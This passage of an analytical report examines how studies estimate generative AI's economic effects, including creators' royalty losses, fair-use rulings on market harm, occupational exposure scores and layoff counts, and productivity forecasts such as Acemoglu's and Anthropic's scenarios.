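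PMP reasonably relied on judgment, since in 2024 there was little sales data to measure the effect with, and collecting societies know better than most people where creators' money comes from. But it gave one rate per segment and no range, which is a weakness because readers can't tell whether the experts agreed on 30 percent for digital services or made guesses from 5 to 60 percent.

### The assumption about streaming

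PMP expects AI music to earn 20 percent of the revenue of traditional streaming services in 2028, about €10 billion, and treats all of it as money that human-made music would otherwise have earned. It expects new AI-based services to add €1.4 billion to the market. So about 88 percent of AI's streaming revenue would come at the expense of human works.

One-for-one substitution is easier to defend here than for piracy. Streaming services generally pay rights holders from a common pool, in proportion to their tracks' share of plays. If AI tracks get a fifth of the plays, they take a fifth of the pool, even if their listeners would otherwise have played nothing. For streaming, then, the 20 percent market share is weaker than the one-for-one assumption, and the services will be able to check that share against their own records before 2028.

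PMP's least visible assumptions concern digital sources other than music streaming, because it published only an average rate for the whole digital segment. It puts creators' loss from music streaming at about €0.9 billion, so the remaining loss of more than €1 billion must come from social media, video streaming and games. PMP also put creators' share of streaming revenue without AI at 8.2 percent, or roughly €4.5 billion in 2028, which leaves about €2.4 billion for the other digital sources. AI would therefore have to take nearly half of that €2.4 billion. This may prove right, since platforms can offer users AI music without paying songwriters, but it is a much bolder claim than 20 percent.

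### Changing one rate

The sensitivity test in the table shows how much depends on the judgment about digital services. Only the rate for digital services changes, while PMP's forecasts and its other rates stay the same.

| Share of digital royalties lost | Digital loss | Total music loss | Share of all music royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €0 | €1.7bn | 11% |
| 10% | €0.7bn | €2.4bn | 15% |
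| 20% | €1.4bn | €3.1bn | 20% |
| 30% (PMP) | €2.1bn | €3.8bn | 24% |
| 40% | €2.8bn | €4.5bn | 28% |
| 50% | €3.5bn | €5.2bn | 33% |

Each change of ten percentage points in the substitution rates moves the total by about €0.7 billion a year. If the true rate in every segment were half what the experts estimated, the total would be €1.9 billion, or 12 percent.

A "loss" of €3.8 billion from €15.8 billion would still leave €12 billion, slightly more than the €11.8 billion that the societies collected in 2023. By PMP's own numbers, music creators' royalties would barely grow over five years, which would be a real cut after inflation. A songwriter who hears that 24 percent of revenue is at risk would probably expect to earn a quarter less than today, but the study doesn't project that.

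### The audiovisual estimate

The projected loss for audiovisual creators, 21 percent or €4.5 billion in 2028, is similar to the music figure but depends on different evidence. Royalties that the societies collect account for only about €0.1 billion of it. For translators' and screenwriters' royalties, PMP states explicitly that it set the share lost equal to the share of the market that AI would take, which again assumes one-for-one substitution.

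Nearly all the rest comes from fees that producers pay directly. PMP forecast that the world will spend €229 billion on audiovisual production in 2028. It assumed that directors and their co-authors receive 4 to 5 percent of this, that screenwriters receive another 4 to 5 percent, and that AI will cost these groups 15 to 20 percent of their fees. It calculated a loss of €3.1 billion. For people who translate and adapt works for dubbing and subtitles, it applied a loss rate of 56 percent to €2.2 billion of income, giving a loss of about €1.3 billion.

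On a €229 billion base, using 5 percent instead of 4 percent changes the estimated loss by about €0.8 billion, which is eight times the entire loss from royalties.

This loss would come mainly from producers using AI tools and paying people less for scripts, direction and translation, rather than from AI works replacing human ones. PMP expects complete AI productions to take only 2 to 13 percent of the markets it examined, from television to social media. Lower pay is a plausible harm, especially for translators, whose work AI could already do for simpler programs in 2024, but it resembles automation in other jobs more than piracy.

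CISAC's largest total, €22 billion, is the sum of cumulative five-year losses of €10 billion for music and €12 billion for audiovisual work, so it is not comparable to any industry's yearly income. The annual figure for 2028 is €8.5 billion.

### Goldmedia's 27 percent

The consultancy Goldmedia reached a similar percentage in an earlier study for GEMA and SACEM, the German and French music authors' societies. The societies released the study while the European Union was finalizing its AI law. GEMA announced that AI put 27 percent of creators' revenue at risk, a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion for the two societies' members by 2028.

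The similarity of the 24 and 27 percent estimates is weaker confirmation than it looks. GEMA and SACEM belong to CISAC, and PMP interviewed people from both. If the same experts' expectations influenced both studies, the results would tend to be similar even if those expectations were wrong.

Goldmedia also used a market analysis, expert interviews and a survey of over 15,000 members. Of the respondents, 35 percent had already used AI in their work (51 percent of those under 35), and 71 percent feared that AI would deprive them of their income. The survey can show how creators use AI and how worried they are, but not how many commissions AI will replace, because a composer has little way of knowing what an advertising agency will do in 2028.

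The societies together have about 300,000 members, so only about one in twenty answered. The replies may overrepresent the most worried, as in the US International Trade Commission's voluntary survey.

### The case that AI works add to the market

AI companies and their allies argue that AI mostly produces works that would not otherwise exist. For example, someone who generates a comic song for a friend's birthday would not have hired a composer, so the substitution rate for that song is zero. PMP largely accepted this example, judging that songs people generate for their own amusement would have no direct effect on creators' revenue, though they could reduce the share of human tracks in streaming.

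People also use AI to make works of their own. The UK government's assessment of possible changes to copyright law, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 43 percent of businesses in the creative industries used AI in December 2025, compared with 25 percent of all businesses. But the official definition of the creative industries includes software companies, 56 percent of which used AI. The share in music, performing and visual arts was 12 percent, so the overall figure is poor evidence that musicians and painters are sharing in the benefits.

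In court, the industry's supporters have relied more on legal principle than on measurement. In April 2026, the technology trade association CCIA (2026) and two allied groups filed a brief in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, arguing that copyright exists to promote progress and not to protect incumbents from competition. Sag (2026) made a related argument in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI. He described the harm from AI works flooding a market as speculative and collective, and a poor fit for a law of individual rights. He allowed that indirect substitution might count in appropriate circumstances.

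Neither argument includes a substitution rate. Even if AI enlarges the market, existing creators can lose. They do in PMP's streaming forecast, where €1.4 billion of new revenue accompanies a €10 billion shift away from human works. The industry would need to show that the new demand is large and that much of it goes to human creators.

Some economic studies on the tech industry's side do not address substitution. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) summarizes a critique of three reports by supporters of a British copyright exception for AI training. One criticism is that the reports did not assess how the exception would affect the creative industries. Leaving a loss out of the total has the same effect as assuming it is zero. Copyright Agency represents rights holders, so it had an interest in publicizing the critique, but anyone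 can check whether the reports contain such an assessment.

### What judges made of the evidence

In the United States the dispute depends on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including the copying's effect on the market for the original work. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether AI companies could train their models on authors' books. As Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains, both found that the authors had failed to show any market harm, but they disagreed about what could count as harm.

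*Training on Trial* (2026), an article in a copyright journal, describes how one judge, Vince Chhabria, took seriously a theory called market dilution. Under this theory, a model can harm an author without reproducing any of their pages, by generating so many competing books that fewer people buy the author's. Another judge, William Alsup, who ruled in a case against Anthropic, was dismissive. He compared the complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to competing works.

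In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California regarded market harm as the most important factor, yet he ruled for Meta. His stated reason was that the plaintiffs "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all", and he declined to infer the harm without it.

He also rejected two other claims of harm, according to Ballard Spahr (2025). Meta's models could not reproduce substantial parts of the books, and their output was typically limited to excerpts of around 50 words, so nobody could use them instead of buying a copy. He considered the authors' claim to lost license fees for AI training circular, because anyone who copies without permission has by definition not paid for a license.

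The ruling was still a warning to AI companies. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes Chhabria's prediction that in similar cases "the plaintiffs will often win" if they bring better evidence of market effects. The US Copyright Office took a similar view. According to The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split*, the Office's position suggests that courts should consider how the widespread use of AI might erode the incentive to create, even before the harm is complete.

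A study like PMP's would only partly meet this demand. It covers a whole industry, while a plaintiff has to show harm to the market for particular works. It also compares a world with generative AI to a world without it, whereas the lawsuits concern copying without a license. PMP's report mentions Jen, a music generator trained on licensed catalogs. If everyone used Jen, AI songs might dilute the market just as much, but a court could not blame unlicensed training. A plaintiff would need to show how much less dilution there would have been if the companies had used only licensed material.

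Rights holders can partly avoid the problem by arguing about license fees instead of lost sales. In its brief in the OpenAI litigation, Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that robust markets for AI training licenses already exist and that courts should recognize harm to them. If judges accept this, a plaintiff can cite the price of a license instead of a substitution rate. Chhabria's circularity objection is an obstacle to this argument, though a weaker one once many companies are paying for licenses.

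The publishers' case against Anthropic was still open in late October 2026. Earlier that month the judge had suggested that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Those categories also matter for measuring substitution, because the full lyrics of a song may replace a visit to a licensed lyrics site, while a new verse about someone's cat probably replaces nothing.

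### The British government's refusal to name a figure

The British government considered the same issue in March 2026, when it published its assessment of four options for copyright and AI, ranging from requiring licenses for all training to a broad exception that would require none. It gave no monetary costs or benefits for any of them and did not choose a preferred option, because the evidence was changing too quickly. It wrote that AI could both compete with human creators and make them more productive, and that the net effect on the creative sector was unclear. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published alongside the assessment, also says only that AI outputs "may compete" with the creators whose work the models learn from.

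Neither the CISAC study nor Goldmedia's appears in the assessment's footnotes. One good reason to leave them out is that neither estimates how much each legal option would change the displacement of British composers by AI music, which ministers needed to know. Developers train most leading models abroad, so displacement could happen whatever Parliament decides. The assessment called the effect of the legal options on displacement highly uncertain.

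Officials treated some of the technology industry's evidence with similar caution. When they cited a survey in which 83 percent of respondents expected transparency rules to delay AI products, they added that CCIA had conducted it and that CCIA's members largely supported an exception. They also cited CCIA research showing more AI investment in countries with flexible copyright laws, but pointed out that this did not imply causation. In official survey data, only about 1 percent of businesses considered copyright risk a barrier to using AI.

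The assessment still gave pound figures for the potential gains from AI but none for the work AI might displace, so a minister who skimmed it would see only the cost of slowing AI down. It repeated the government's £55–140 billion range for AI adoption and projected that the AI sector could contribute £20–90 billion in 2030. It also projected from past trends that the creative industries would grow by £60 billion by 2035, but acknowledged that this took no account of AI. The government has commissioned research to build a framework for estimating the effects of copyright reform on both sectors.

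## Exposure: from tasks AI could do to jobs at risk and hours saved

Projections about jobs and growth usually start with exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure what employers will do with the technology, so authors can turn the same score into a projected gain in output or loss of jobs, depending on how they assume employers will use it.

### How researchers score an occupation

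Most exposure scores begin with O*NET, a database of the tasks in around 800 occupations, sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Researchers rate each task by whether AI could do it or speed it up. They weight each rating by the task's importance or the time it takes, then add up the ratings to get a score for the occupation. To get a total for the economy, they multiply each score by the number of people in the occupation, or by their wages, and add up the results.

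The best-known rating scale comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. According to a March 2026 Anthropic study of AI and the labor market that used the scale, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a teacher spends 20 percent of the week marking homework (score 1), 30 percent preparing lessons (0.5) and 50 percent managing a classroom (0). The teacher's exposure is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, or 35 percent. A researcher who counted only the tasks that a model could speed up on its own would get 20 percent, and one who counted every task with a score above 0 would get 50 percent.

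A job scores 100 percent if AI could at least halve the time each of its tasks takes. The work might still need half the hours, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do the whole job.

The ratings partly match how people use AI. Anthropic found that only 3 percent of the observed use of its model Claude was for tasks with a score of 0. But the ratings describe what language models could do in early 2023, and models have become far more capable since then, so a score of 0 may now be out of date.

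### One procedure, two headlines

Public First's study for Google and the Senate staff report both used this procedure, with a language model as the rater.

| Step | Public First for Google | Senate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks rated | About 17,000 | 15,638 |
| Question to the model | How likely is AI to cut the time taken by at least half? | Could AI or machines automate this within ten years: not at all, with a human involved, partly, or fully? |
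| Weights | Importance, frequency and relevance | Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones |
| Scaled up by | Employment and average wages | Number of employees in 2023 |
| Headline figure | Over £400 billion in value | 97 million jobs replaced |

Public First treated saved time as a gain, which is right if workers use that time to produce something else of value. If employers instead want the same output from fewer people, automated work means lost jobs, which is how the Senate staff treated it. An employer can't do both with the same hour, but across the economy, total output still rises if the people who lose their jobs find other work, even though they may end up with lower pay.

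Public First, Google's consultants, also estimated that Google's new AI tools could save the average British worker over 100 hours a year, and presented this as the largest improvement in worker productivity since Google Search. In a company with 1,600 employees who each work 1,600 hours a year, the saving would come to 160,000 hours, or the working time of 100 people. A union could use the same estimate to warn that the company might cut 100 jobs.

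The Senate HELP Committee staff compute an automation score for each occupation but don't explain the most important step, "converting this score to a percentage of employees displaced". If AI could automate 40 percent of a nurse's tasks, hospitals might employ the same nurses and have them spend more time with patients. The staff's table instead shows 40 percent of registered nurses, or 1,309,563 people, losing their jobs. The estimate relies on a chatbot's ratings, which can't support such an exact number.

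The staff's question also covered automated machines, not just language models, which helps explain why fast food and counter workers top their list, with a projected 89 percent of jobs replaced. In Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for, cooks, bartenders and dishwashers have no measurable exposure. The two results are compatible because the staff's figure is a guess about all machines over the next ten years, while Anthropic's data record what people do with one company's language model today. But a reader who sees "exposed to AI" in both places could easily take them for measurements of the same thing.

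The report's subtitle attributes the possible losses to "AI and Automation". The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, attributes them to AI alone in its headline but mentions both in its text.

Neither study describes checking the model's ratings against those of people who do the jobs. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what AI can do, including predictions by companies that sell it, and its ratings may reflect their optimism or alarm. Because both studies used the same kind of rater, they could share the same errors, even though their sponsors wanted different things.

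### From an exposed task to a lost job

Five things have to happen, or fail to happen, before an exposed task costs someone a job:

1. **Use.** The employer has to use AI for the task.
2. **Time saved.** AI has to reduce the hours the task takes, including the time people spend correcting its mistakes.
3. **Demand.** Customers have to buy too little extra output to absorb the saved hours.
4. **Headcount.** The employer has to turn the saved hours into fewer posts.
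5. **New work.** Any new tasks that AI creates have to be too few to make up the difference.

In a hypothetical country, accountants spend 60 percent of their hours on tasks that AI could speed up. (The Senate staff's figure for the share of accountants' jobs replaced is 64 percent.) Firms use AI for half of this work, or 30 percent of all hours, and AI halves the time it takes, saving 15 percent of all hours. Checking the output and answering clients' questions about it adds back 5 percent. The same work therefore takes 90 percent as many hours as before. The effect on jobs then depends on how much more accounting clients buy.

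| | No extra demand | Moderate extra demand | Large extra demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Labor needed for the same output | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Growth in demand | 0% | 11% | 25% |
| Accountants afterward | 90,000 | 100,000 | 112,500 |
| Change in jobs | −10,000 | 0 | +12,500 |

As a formula:

workers afterward = workers before × (1 − exposure × use × time saved + new work) × (1 + growth in demand)

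If accounting firms' only cost is wages and they pass the whole saving on to clients, the price falls by 10 percent. Jobs then grow if the lower price raises sales by more than 11 percent, and shrink if it raises them by less. Every company already files accounts, so a lower price might not raise sales of that service much. Cheaper financial advice might sell more, because many small firms buy none now.

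Losses could also be much larger. If AI did 90 percent of the exposed work without help, demand did not grow and no new work appeared, 54,000 of the 100,000 jobs would be lost. A projection that converts 60 percent exposure directly into 60,000 lost jobs relies on even more extreme assumptions about AI use, demand and new work, without stating them.

Anthropic calculates that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude's actual use covered only 33 percent. For example, authorizing drug refills for pharmacies scores 1 on the Eloundou scale, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result can all delay use. The 33 percent figure probably understates total AI use, since people also use other companies' models, and it will rise.

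Anthropic also compared exposure with the US government's projections of job growth to 2034. The theoretical scores didn't correlate with the projections. Anthropic's measure counts only tasks that people use Claude for at work and gives more weight to full automation. It correlated slightly, with projected growth 0.6 points lower for every ten points of additional exposure. This only compares one projection with another, but it's a reason to prefer measures of how people use AI over measures of what AI could do.

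The Senate report contains an example of how demand affects job losses. JPMorgan Chase told investors in 2025 that it expected headcount in its operations division to fall by about 10 percent over five years while the business grew by more than 25 percent, a productivity gain of over 40 percent. Without that growth, a 40 percent gain would let the bank do the same work with 29 percent fewer people. The Senate staff's summary mentions the 10 percent cut, but the growth appears only in a table later in the report.

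Saved hours don't automatically lead to fewer jobs either. If AI saves each of ten clerks a tenth of their time, the savings add up to one clerk's hours, but all ten still have work to do. A large office can redistribute that work and leave the next vacancy unfilled, but a business that saves a tenth of its only bookkeeper's time still needs a bookkeeper.

Economists disagree about which pattern of exposure threatens jobs most. Anthropic cites work by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb on jobs whose tasks all depend on one another, in which employment might fall only once AI has reached every task. Menaka Hampole and colleagues found that higher average exposure reduces demand for labor, but that concentrating the exposure in a few tasks can offset this, presumably because workers can shift to the others. An average exposure score, such as 60 percent, doesn't show whether a job's tasks depend on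 one another or how the exposure is spread across them.

New work is the hardest step to estimate because nobody can list occupations that don't exist yet. The Senate staff cite research by economists at MIT and Boston University, which found that new work once offset the labor displaced by automation but fell short between 1987 and 2016. This finding is a fair reason not to assume that new jobs will always make up for lost ones, but it doesn't justify leaving new jobs out altogether.

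### What executives expect and what "disrupted" means

Some researchers survey managers about their plans rather than rate tasks. Managers know their businesses and make hiring decisions, so this could avoid several of the steps above. The best-known example from the entertainment industry is CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). The Animation Guild, a union with more than 5,000 members, commissioned it with the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. Its headline projection was that generative AI would disrupt 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026.

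CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in November and December 2023. It asked whether they expected AI to consolidate or replace job titles in their division over three years, and what percentage of jobs this would affect. It used a formula it didn't publish to calculate a "displacement score" for each industry from the answers, and supplemented the score with employment statistics, job postings and data on skills.

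The last step is to multiply the number of jobs in each industry by the share disrupted. In film, television and animation, 21.4 percent of 555,000 jobs is about 118,500. In gaming, 13.4 percent of 390,500 jobs is about 52,400. The gaming share comes from only 60 respondents, some of whom worked in streaming and social media, so a few different answers could have changed the total by thousands of jobs.

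CVL used "disruption" for managers' expectations that AI would consolidate or replace tasks, and explained in a footnote that earlier research was neutral on whether AI would replace workers or help them. It also described jobs with enough affected tasks to be "either consolidated, replaced, or eliminated". By that definition, if two sound editors' jobs are merged into one, both count as disrupted, and so might a job that continues under a new title with different duties. CVL acknowledged in its conclusion that the figure "doesn't necessarily translate to 204,000 job losses". But elsewhere it called the same jobs "displaced" or "adversely affected", and a reader who saw only those passages would reasonably think of dismissals.

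The Los Angeles Times (2024) handled this fairly well. It reported that AI would disrupt 62,000 jobs in California, named the groups behind the study and explained that a disrupted job was one in which AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate a significant number of tasks. That definition is looser than some of CVL's own wording, and nobody can convert the 62,000 figure into a number of people out of work.

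The figure is also gross rather than net. CVL counted only existing jobs and did not model new occupations, although most of the managers reported that AI had already created new job titles in their organizations. But CVL also left out freelancers, who do much of the work in entertainment and are easier to drop than employees, so it expected the true number to be much higher.

The respondents were managers with no obvious reason to help a union make its case, so the survey is more credible than a poll of worried animators would have been. But managers can also exaggerate what a fashionable technology will let them do, and 72 percent of these respondents had already started using AI or planning to use it. The forecast period has nearly ended, and a later section compares the forecast with what happened.

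Other surveys of employers give very different impressions:

| Survey | What managers reported |
|---|---|
| CVL Economics, late 2023 | 75% said AI had already supported eliminating, reducing or consolidating jobs in their division |
| World Economic Forum, 2025 | 40% of companies planned to reduce their workforce because of AI |
| US Census Bureau | 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with gains as common as losses |
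| Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity |

The Senate staff quoted the World Economic Forum's result. The last two appear in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review of the evidence by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

Some of the difference comes from the industries and the wording of the questions. CVL's question covered a sector where AI image and sound tools were spreading quickly, and it included consolidating jobs, which can happen without anyone leaving. All four percentages also count firms or managers rather than jobs, so a company that intends to cut one post counts as much in the 40 percent as one that intends to cut 10,000. The number of posts matters more for projecting job losses than the number of employers who expect to lose some.

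### Employment in exposed occupations so far

Three years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a better test than expectations, and they show little effect on workers as a whole. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab, writing for the think tank Brookings, found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed remarkably steady over the first 33 months. SIEPR reports that between 2022 and 2026, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more among the most exposed workers.

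Anthropic's researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, even though their chief executive had warned of unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic sells AI and might like to publish reassuring results, but independent researchers found much the same. Anthropic estimated that its method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

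Young workers are the exception. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for many American employers. They report that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

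The 19 percent gap combines a fall in employment in the exposed group with growth in the less exposed group. From November 2022, employment fell by about 11 percent in the first group and grew by about 10 percent in the second. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, or 19 percent less. Just over half of the gap is therefore a fall in the exposed group's employment, and the rest is growth that the group missed. The gap does not mean that 19 percent of these young people lost their jobs, and most of the adjustment seems to have come from employers hiring fewer young people instead of dismissing them.

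There are good reasons to think AI is part of the cause. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are left out, and it kept widening well after interest rates had peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment has been flat or rising in those where AI mostly assists workers.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gaps in ADP's data are larger than those in national surveys. Their estimates also become more sensitive to the choice of method once they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

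Timing is also a problem for the AI explanation. According to a Brookings review of the research, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began falling in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. SIEPR adds that later versions of the Stanford analysis, which have more controls, show no notable decline for entry-level workers until 2024. By then AI was more capable and more firms were using it, so AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

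Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the pattern on public data. They measured the difference in employment change between exposed and other jobs among young workers, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. In government records of employment by industry, this calculation gives a relative fall of about 16 percent for young workers in exposed industries. It gives similar falls around earlier recessions, about 15 percent for 2001 and 18 percent for 2008–09, before generative AI could have been the cause.

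This weakens the case that the recent fall is unique to AI, but the pattern isn't quite the same. In the earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for both age groups. This time it fell for young workers, while the estimate for older workers is slightly positive but imprecise. Meng and Chen also found a relative fall of about 12 percent in a household survey, but when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, it shrank to about 2 percent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. They conclude that exposed jobs have probably become harder for the youngest workers to get, but that this kind of data can't establish AI as the reason.

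Studies of other groups also give mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on an online freelance platform where writing jobs fell 2 percent within four months of ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2 percent. Another study found less demand for freelance writing and translation but 24 percent more for machine learning programming. Freelancers are a useful early indicator because clients can stop hiring them without laying anyone off. A large Danish study that linked workers' AI use to their employers found changes in tasks but not in employment, hours or earnings.

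Together, these results fit a projection of harm concentrated among people starting their careers much better than one of mass unemployment. They don't rule out larger losses later, since they describe the effects of earlier models at a time when many firms were only experimenting. But anyone who projects tens of millions of lost jobs has to explain why the relationship between exposure and employment will become much stronger than it has been.

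### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted evidence of job losses is a monthly count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. According to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October, and attributed 20,992 of them, or 28 percent, to AI. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (中财网, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports 142,393 AI-related cuts from January to November, up 160 percent from the same months of 2025.

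These are announced cuts, which employers may make over several years or not at all. Procter & Gamble, for instance, plans to cut 20 to 30 percent of its product supply staff through automation by 2030. Yet Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), reprinted from The Hill, says employers "shed" 75,321 jobs in a single month. A few large announcements can also dominate the count. November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, which was therefore only about 1,300, although AI use obviously did not grow that much in a month.

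AI accounted for 21 percent of the cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with about 5 percent a year earlier. Part of that increase occurred because employers announced 41 percent fewer cuts in total. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12 percent.

The larger problem is that employers themselves choose which reason to give for a layoff. A chief executive who blames AI can present the layoff as modernization, which investors will probably prefer to an admission of overhiring or weak sales. SIEPR's economists think some of these layoffs have more to do with overhiring during the pandemic, or with freeing up money to invest in AI. In the second case, AI is a cause of the layoff because the company needs money for it, not because it replaces anyone's work. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing"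 their layoffs.

Employers could also have the opposite motive, since a company that fears bad publicity or a union dispute may prefer to call the same cuts a restructuring. The count also leaves out jobs that employers never fill. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that the adjustment happens mainly through hiring, a count of layoffs would miss most of the effect on young workers while including many cuts that had little to do with AI.

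The Senate staff want to amend the federal law on layoff notices so that companies have to report when automation is the reason. That would produce better records, but they would still rely on the employer's explanation. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast that an employer's plan should name the work AI will change. Requiring this would be more useful, because anyone could then check whether the company used AI for that work and whether it later hired other people to do it.

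## Adoption, savings and timing: why one formula gives tenfold differences

Growth projections use the same exposure scores as job projections, but they also require assumptions about how many exposed tasks firms will use AI for, how much that will save and when. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put these assumptions into a short formula. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), an economy's output per combined unit of labor and capital, by 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got 6.8 percent.

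### The formula and its inputs

TFP gain = exposed tasks' share of GDP × share of those tasks profitable to automate × cost saving × labor share

In Acemoglu's version, exposed tasks account for 20 percent of GDP, and firms can profitably automate 23 percent of them, which comes to 4.6 percent of GDP. AI cuts the labor cost of those tasks by 27 percent. Since labor is 53.5 percent of the cost, the total cost of the tasks falls by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent.

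MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists both sets of inputs. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66 percent would become if only one of his inputs changed to Aghion and Bunel's value.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks' share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
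| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | |

No single disagreement accounts for the tenfold gap. The largest, over exposure, would only triple Acemoglu's result.

Some of the inputs are also easier to check than others. Economists have measured cost savings in experiments with customer service agents, professional writers and programmers, though they have to assume that other tasks will show similar savings. The share of tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years is a forecast. It depends on the future price of AI and the cost of rebuilding a firm's procedures around it, and no trial can measure either in advance.

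Acemoglu's estimate now looks low. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, who on average expected AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years. This appears to be labor productivity, and multiplying it by a labor share of 57 percent gives a TFP gain of about 0.8 percent, more than Acemoglu projected for the whole decade. But nine in ten of them said that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years, so past experience gives their forecast little support.

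Most people are more interested in GDP than in TFP, and GDP rises by more because firms usually invest more when they become more productive. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Acemoglu's range for GDP growth over ten years as 0.93 to 1.16 percent if AI leads to a modest increase in investment, and 1.4 to 1.56 percent if there is an investment boom. Depending on whether they wanted a small number or a larger one, someone could quote his TFP estimate of 0.66 percent or his GDP estimate of 1.56 percent from the same work.

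### Anthropic's three scenarios

The calculator also includes a set of inputs from the AI industry. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) modeled the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme progress in AI.

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of cases in which firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
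| Productivity gain in each case | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Labor share | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The third row can't be compared directly with Acemoglu's cost saving. If a task costs 27 percent less, the same money buys 1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37 times as much of it, a productivity gain of 37 percent. The 35 percent productivity gain in the modest scenario is therefore equivalent to a cost saving of about 26 percent, almost the same as Acemoglu's. Entering 35 percent into his formula as a cost saving would overstate the result by about a third.

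The modest scenario's other inputs are also close to Acemoglu's, but its gain arrives in six years instead of ten. The extreme scenario's gain is 19 times the modest one's, so the spread within this paper is wider than the gap between Acemoglu and his critics.

Anthropic produced the paper, so it is a commissioned projection by the definition used for Google's and the unions' studies. The Anthropic Institute published it as a working paper, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can try their own assumptions, credits the model to the company's economics team. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) identifies the lead author, Anton Korinek, as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies. Brown's *How AI might reshape the economy* (2026) identifies another of the five authors, Peter McCrory,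 as an Anthropic economist.

Anthropic would benefit if investors believed the extreme scenario, in which GDP grows at more than seven times its current pace. But the paper discloses its inputs, and a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to include a scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The range is also so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it, which is a weakness.

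### How the scenarios became a British forecast

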